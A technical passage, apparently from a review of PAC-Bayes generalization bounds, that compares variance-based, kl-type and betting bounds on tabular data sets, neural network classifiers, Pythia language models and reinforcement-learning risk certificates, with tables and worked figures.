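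| Data set | Examples | Training loss | Test loss | PAC-Bayes-kl | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Parkinsons telemonitoring | 5,875 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.242 | 0.264 |

The variance bound cuts the penalty by about a fifth on the two larger sets but raises it by 17 per cent on the concrete data, as expected with only about 820 training examples. Training and test losses are almost equal in all three cases, so both bounds greatly overstate the gap between them.

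(The published values are larger than the described set-up implies. The KL divergence between these two balls is d·ln 10 for d weights, or about 25 for the wine data, and the kl bound would then be about 0.144 instead of 0.175. The runs may have used other settings.)

### Classification and the effect of the prior

For 0–1 losses, Mhammedi and colleagues measure variance against reference predictors trained on the two halves of the sample. They fitted regularised logistic regressions to eight public data sets and used Gaussian posteriors, choosing the posterior width separately for each bound. They mainly compared their bound, using priors learned from the two halves, with Maurer's PAC-Bayes-kl bound, using a fixed prior centred at zero.

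An appendix repeats the experiment with learned priors for every method. The table puts both versions of the kl bound side by side.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error | Reference bound, learned priors | kl, fixed prior | kl, learned priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.459 |
| Breast cancer | 560 | 0.068 | 0.185 | 0.159 | 0.164 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.046 | 0.191 | 0.216 | 0.152 |
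| Banknote | 1,098 | 0.058 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Chess endgame (kr-vs-kp) | 2,556 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.198 |

The reference bound is tighter than the kl bound with a fixed prior on six of the eight data sets, and on Mushroom it is a third as large. It is tighter than the kl bound with learned priors only on Adult, by 0.003. Nearly all of the improvement in the main comparison therefore comes from the priors. On Adult, learning the priors lowers the kl bound by 0.036, twelve times the further reduction from the reference predictors. Learning the priors loosens the kl bound on the two smallest data sets, where half the sample is too little to learn a useful prior.

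The confidence terms of both bounds with learned priors need the small corrections described earlier. On a rough estimate, the corrections don't change which bound is tighter on seven data sets, and they make the two bounds about equal on Adult.

The appendix also includes Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, with a prior learned from the first half of the data and a posterior trained and evaluated on the second. It gives 0.200 on Adult and 0.023 on Mushroom, and is looser than the kl bound with learned priors on every data set. This is expected for 0–1 losses, where Tolstikhin and Seldin never claimed an advantage.

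These experiments used only the two half-sample references, not the ones trained on progressively more data. A fair test of the method would also need both a large sample and a large KL divergence. The Adult dataset comes closest to that.

### Synthetic tests of the betting bound

Jang and colleagues tested their theorem on problems with known answers, using sample sizes from 2 to 32,768 with 20 repetitions each. In the first problem, X is a fair coin, θ is 0 or 1, and the loss is Xθ. The prior gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.8, and the posterior gives it 0.9. The second problem uses normally distributed data, a smooth loss with values throughout [0,1], and binomial distributions over seven values of θ.

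In both problems the betting intervals were narrower than those from the kl bound, Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound and two other baselines. To see why, Jang and colleagues also ran a version that replaces each predictor's log-wealth with its kl relaxation but still optimises over the predictors' means separately. For the coin, this version matched the full theorem, because the mean of a 0/1 loss determines its whole distribution. It was still tighter than the ordinary kl bound, which first averages over predictors with very different means. At n = 1,000 the upper penalties would be about 0.056 for the intermediate version and 0.060 for the ordinary kl bound. With the smooth loss, the intermediate version came close to the ordinary kl bound, and almost all of the gain came from using the full distribution of the losses.

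A third test, with n = 32, approximated a Gaussian posterior by sampling predictors from it. The betting interval was wider than the kl interval when the learner drew few predictors, and narrower once it drew enough.

These tests isolate the concentration step, since the posteriors do not depend on the data and the KL divergences in the first two problems are only 0.04 and 0.15. They confirm that the theorem uses the losses efficiently, but they do not show how much it would tighten the bound for a trained predictor with a KL divergence in the hundreds.

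### McAllester's objection

McAllester's objection from 2013, that variance can gain at most a factor of two, compares the zero-variance case with a bound that already adapts to a small mean loss. Let r = b(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n. For a λ above ½ fixed in advance, the second bound is

L(ρ) ≤ (L̂(ρ) + λr)/(1 − 1/(2λ)).

The zero-variance bound is roughly L̂(ρ) + r. Setting λ = 1 in the other bound gives twice that, hence the factor of two.

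The factor is usually much smaller than two. With the best λ, the second bound divided by the zero-variance bound is exactly

1 + √(1 − (L̂(ρ)/(L̂(ρ) + r))²).

This approaches 2 only when the training loss is tiny compared with r. In the running example it is 1.23.

Using the empirical variance can improve even less on the kl bound, lowering the bound on the risk by at most 1/e, or 37 per cent, for a given complexity term. Let q be the training loss, p the kl bound on the Gibbs risk, and t = p/q. Since kl(q‖p) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + p − q, the complexity term C/n is at least q(t − 1 − ln t). The zero-variance bound q + C/n is then at least q(t − ln t), so its ratio to p = qt is at least 1 − (ln t)/t. This is smallest at t = e, where it equals 1 − 1/e.

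All the measured reductions except Mushroom's are within this limit. In the running example, the closed form of Tolstikhin and Seldin lowers the bound on the Gibbs risk by 8 per cent, and the full betting theorem lowers it by 13 per cent. A sample variance of zero would allow a reduction of 16 per cent. On the wine and Parkinsons data, the reductions are 7 and 6 per cent. On Mushroom, the bound falls by 67 per cent, from 0.055 to 0.018. This is more than using the variance could achieve at a fixed complexity, so part of the reduction must come from a change in complexity, as the appendix shows.

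McAllester's objection therefore holds for the bound on the risk, but it is weaker for the penalty, which falls from 0.045 to 0.0135 in the running example and could fall to about 0.006 in the limit.

Using the empirical variance also helps more when the assumed loss range is too wide. Suppose the learner clips the squared error at 10 instead of 1, but no observed loss exceeds 1. The kl bound then rises to 0.390, while the directly solved betting relaxation gives 0.310, which is 21 per cent lower.

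### Neural network classifiers

Neural networks often classify nearly all of their training examples correctly. At a low error rate, the variance of a 0–1 loss almost equals its mean, so using the variance gives no improvement over the kl bound, and having to estimate it loosens the variance bound.

With a training error of 1 per cent and the other values of the running example unchanged, the kl penalty is 0.015. Solving the betting relaxation directly gives a penalty of 0.017, and Tolstikhin and Seldin's closed form gives 0.025. At zero training error, the kl penalty is 0.006 and their closed form gives 0.016.

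Adding noise to the weights raises the training error, but seldom enough to make the variance much smaller than the mean loss. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, the posterior-average training error in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments was around 0.03. The variance is then 0.029, and using it in place of the mean would shrink the main term by 1.5 per cent.

In classification, there are two other ways to use low variance. One is to compare the network with a reference predictor, as in the recursive method of Wu and colleagues. The other is to evaluate a loss that takes many values, such as the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. The log loss can vary widely between examples even when the network's most probable answer is always right and the 0–1 loss is therefore always zero. However, the log loss has no upper limit,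 so one must be set before a bound can be applied.

### Language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). Its training loss is the average log loss per token, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds this loss with an empirical version of Freedman's inequality, which is Bernstein's inequality for martingales.

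Let X_k be the loss on token k, and let Y_k be a guess at X_k made before token k appears. Finzi and colleagues take the average loss that would result if the model's own probabilities generated the token. Assume that X_k exceeds Y_k by less than Δ, and write A_k = (Y_k − X_k)/Δ. Then, with high probability,

(1/n)·Σ E[X_k | past] ≤ (1/n)·Σ X_k + (Δ/s)·(C + (1/n)·Σ v(sA_k)),

where v(x) = x − ln(1 + x). The learner may pick s after seeing the data from a finite grid between 0 and 1.

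The proof uses the same factors as a betting argument. Given the past, 1 + sA_k has mean 1 + s(Y_k − E[X_k | past])/Δ, which is at most exp(s(Y_k − E[X_k | past])/Δ). Dividing each factor by this exponential and multiplying the results gives a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1. The bound then follows from Markov's inequality and some rearranging. For small x, v(x) is close to x²/2, so the last sum measures how much the losses differ from the guesses.

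There is no KL divergence between continuous distributions here. Finzi and colleagues compress each model to b bits per parameter and give shorter descriptions more prior mass. For N parameters and D tokens the complexity per token is

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + ln(K/δ)/D,

where K is the number of grid values. This matches a PAC-Bayes bound with a posterior on a single compressed model. To limit the loss, they mix the model's probabilities with a small share of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting penalty is at most

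C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

Here Σ measures loss variation, √(2C) is the penalty for the mixing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from compression.

They evaluated this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public, at checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At 4 bits per parameter, C is about 0.139. Their fitted curve for the loss variation is Σ = 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which yields these contributions:

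| Term, in nats per token | 70 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V, for V = 50,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Mixing cost √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Loss variation Σ·√C | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The variance term shrinks with scale, but it is small to begin with. The range term dominates because the complexity C is far larger than in the running example, where it is 0.006. When C is this large, the best s is close to 1, so the range contributes about ΔC and the variance only about half the mean squared deviation divided by Δ.

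In a worked example with 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues take Σ to be about 0.1 and get a penalty of 1.8 nats. Their own fit for Σ never falls below 0.27, but using that value would raise the penalty only to 1.9. The bound is loose, since the training loss is around 2 nats, but it is still informative because uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11.

An earlier token-level bound used Azuma's inequality, the martingale counterpart of Hoeffding's. Its main term, ln V·√(C/2), would be about 2.85 nats at the same complexity, compared with 1.6 for the range and variation terms together. A kl-type bound, which is a stricter comparison, would limit the expected loss to about 5.3 nats for a model with 7 billion parameters and a training loss of 2 nats. The new bound gives about 4.0, with both figures taken before the quantisation gap. The reduction is 24 per cent, again below the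 37 per cent limit.

Finzi and colleagues also tried a different measure of complexity, based on how much the loss falls during training. Under this measure, the information in a model grows roughly as √N, so complexity per token declines with scale. The resulting bounds are looser for the Pythia models but improve faster. They extrapolate that this measure gives the shorter description at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

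The guarantee bounds the compressed and mixed model's loss on new draws of single tokens in the contexts of the training text, but not its loss on new documents.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* applies PAC-Bayes bounds to simulated robots that learn to walk. An actor-critic algorithm trains one network to choose actions and others to predict future reward. After training, the researchers froze the action network, ran it for 100 episodes, and then trained a separate network with random weights to predict the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count less. The certificate bounds the squared error of these predictions, so it concerns how predictable the robot's return is.

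*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* uses kl-type bounds instead of bounds based on the sample variance. The paper's reason is that kl-type bounds are the tightest when nothing more is known about the data. Its non-recursive certificates use the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with either a fixed prior or one learned from half the data. Its recursive certificates add split-kl bounds on excess losses, which benefit from low variation without estimating a variance.

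The paper concludes that recursion generally tightens the certificates, but in its detailed tables the plain kl bound with a learned prior is usually tighter. It is smaller than the six-step recursive bound in 20 of 25 cases for fully trained robots, and in 55 of 75 cases across all three stages of training. In one case with the simulated Half-Cheetah, the kl bound is 0.046 and the recursive bound is 0.064, of which 0.048 comes from the last step and 0.016 from earlier ones. Recursion does best on some partly trained robots. For one early version of the Walker2d robot, it lowers the bound from 0.416 to 0.191, though the test error also falls, from 0.272 to 0.059.

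Squared prediction errors take a continuum of values, so a variance-based bound could help here. However, the bounds assume independent examples, and successive states in an episode are strongly correlated. The researchers kept only every third or fifth state, which weakens the dependence but does not remove it. The stated confidence level is therefore approximate for all the certificates in the comparison.
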